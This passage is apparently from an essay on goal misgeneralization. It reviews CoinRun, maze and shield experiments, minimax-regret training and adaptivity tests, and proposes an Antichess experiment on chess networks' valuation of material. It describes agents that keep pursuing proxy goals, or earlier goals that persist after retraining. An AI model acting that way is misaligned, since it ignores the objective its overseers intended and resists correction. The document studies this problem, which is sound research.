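Another experiment from the same study used the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The value estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. The estimate peaked when the agent reached the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. So the policy had learned to go right, while the value network had learned to give high estimates near the wall. Correcting a value estimate therefore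 doesn't guarantee that the policy will change to match. Leela's policy and value outputs also conflict on some sacrifices, although its search combines them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that collect apples and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one attacking monster. The shields lose their value partway through an episode, once the monsters are gone. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step ones, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, long enough to see what happens when the monsters are gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

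### How much contrary evidence is enough

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the keys maze with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in levels that would reveal over-collection. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys until about 10% of the levels were of the revealing kind. In a maze where a mouse had to tell cheese from the dish it usually lay on, 1% was enough.

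They also prove that rare evidence can fail to correct an agent's goal. Suppose the score for a level runs from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. If levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one make up a share α of training, an agent that fails all of them but plays the rest optimally lowers its average score by at most α. When α ≤ ε, training can therefore stop while the agent still pursues the wrong goal.

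Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret on levels with many keys, meaning it scores far below the best possible score, so the method gives it more of those levels. With an exact calculation of the best score, the most flexible version of the method worked at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to 0.001%. But when the researchers estimated the best score from the agent's own past attempts, that version did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze. The agent seldom did well on these levels by chance, so its regret there looked small.

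Self-play resembles this method, since an opponent gains by steering the game into positions that the program misjudges. But the opponent uses the same network, so it misjudges the same positions. That may be why self-play alone left KataGo overrating its ring-shaped groups.

### Values that outlast their training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a different object. They tested 108 agents by offering them pairs of objects, including shapes and colours the agents had never seen. In 90% of cases, a single score for each object predicted which of a new pair an agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when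 the second goal didn't share them.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model. An object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training raises the weights of the current goal's features until the object reaches a target value. In a simplified example with a target of 2, training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. A black cross then already has a value of 1, so further training adds only 0.5 each to black and cross:

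| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then black cross | After black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Black | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cross | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

An agent with the middle column's weights would choose a red ring over a black ring, although its latest training rewarded only black crosses. Red keeps its weight because no red object appeared in the second stage of training. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and no search.

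If a chess network continued training under new rules, the new results would provide evidence about the pieces' value from the start, because every game has pieces on the board.

### What chess and Go provide

Several features of chess and Go favour conditional value, and the maze agents lacked most of them:

| Condition | Chess and Go self-play | Keys and chests | Two-stage mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
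| Results feed back into training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training shows the valued thing failing to help | Often | No | No |
| Task stays the same | Yes | No, keys become plentiful | No, the goal changes |
| Search checks the estimate | Yes | No | No |

Feedback alone is clearly not enough, since the maze agents had it too. The second row probably matters most. In Press and Golubev's chess sample, the player was ahead in material in 5.5% of the bad positions. That is within the 1% to 10% range that the mazes needed, though the comparison is loose. A chess program also plays millions of games, so it sees many such positions. Fortresses are much rarer, and AlphaZero misjudged them until it trained on them.

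Search also gives the value head better evidence to learn from. When an extra piece is useless, search finds moves that exploit this, and those moves affect the game result that the value head trains on. A maze agent that learns without search has to come across such cases by chance as it acts.

The fixed rules help the network learn accurate estimates, but they also make it hard to tell whether the network values material for its own sake. Under these rules, having more material always leads to more wins on average, so games between trained programs can't show how the network would value material if that changed.

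### Changing what wins

The deciding experiment would take a trained chess network, change the winning condition, and continue training. Antichess would suit the purpose, because the pieces move as usual but most of them have negative value. Researchers would remove a knight from a fixed set of positions and record the average drop in the owner's win log-odds, *D<sub>t</sub>*, after *t* new games. A network trained from scratch on Antichess would supply the correct figure, *D*<sub>new</sub>. The share of the old valuation that remains is

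$$F_t = \frac{D_t - D_{\text{new}}}{D_0 - D_{\text{new}}}$$

If the drop starts at 1.5 and should be −0.5, a drop of 0.5 after 10,000 games means that half the old valuation remains.

The speed depends on the learning rate and on how much evidence each game gives, so *F<sub>t</sub>* needs a baseline. King safety would work, because an exposed king is no longer a danger in Antichess. If the network's valuations of material and king safety faded at similar rates, there would be nothing special about material.

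A stricter version would borrow the design of *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020). That paper trained agents to reach the better of two exits, then cut that exit's reward from 4 to 1, below the other's 2. At first the agents encountered the new reward only from positions near that exit. The paper then measured how much more training they needed before they headed for the other exit from the middle of the map. In chess, the network would learn the new rule only from short endings and be tested on middlegames.

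In a small grid world, a program that replanned from an accurate model of its surroundings switched immediately, while Q-learning, which stores a value for each action, lost the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game. On a task with a car on a hill, it lost about 2,200 steps at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for a method without a model.

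Slow adaptation wouldn't prove that a network values material for its own sake. In the grid world, a program that predicted one step ahead lost about 1,700 steps, but one that predicted five steps ahead lost 34,800, because its predictions were based on how it had played before. AlphaZero's value head predicts the result of its own play many moves ahead, so it would probably adapt slowly for the same reason. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) warns that a loss above zero shows only that a method failed to adapt fully, and reveals little about how the method works.

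The best evidence of a lasting preference for material would come from positions that the new games had covered thoroughly. If the network still overrated extra pieces in those positions after unlearning its old evaluation of king safety, that would count against the view that it only uses material to predict results. If the value head had changed but the program still avoided giving up pieces, the policy head would probably be the cause, as with the CoinRun agent that ran through the wall.
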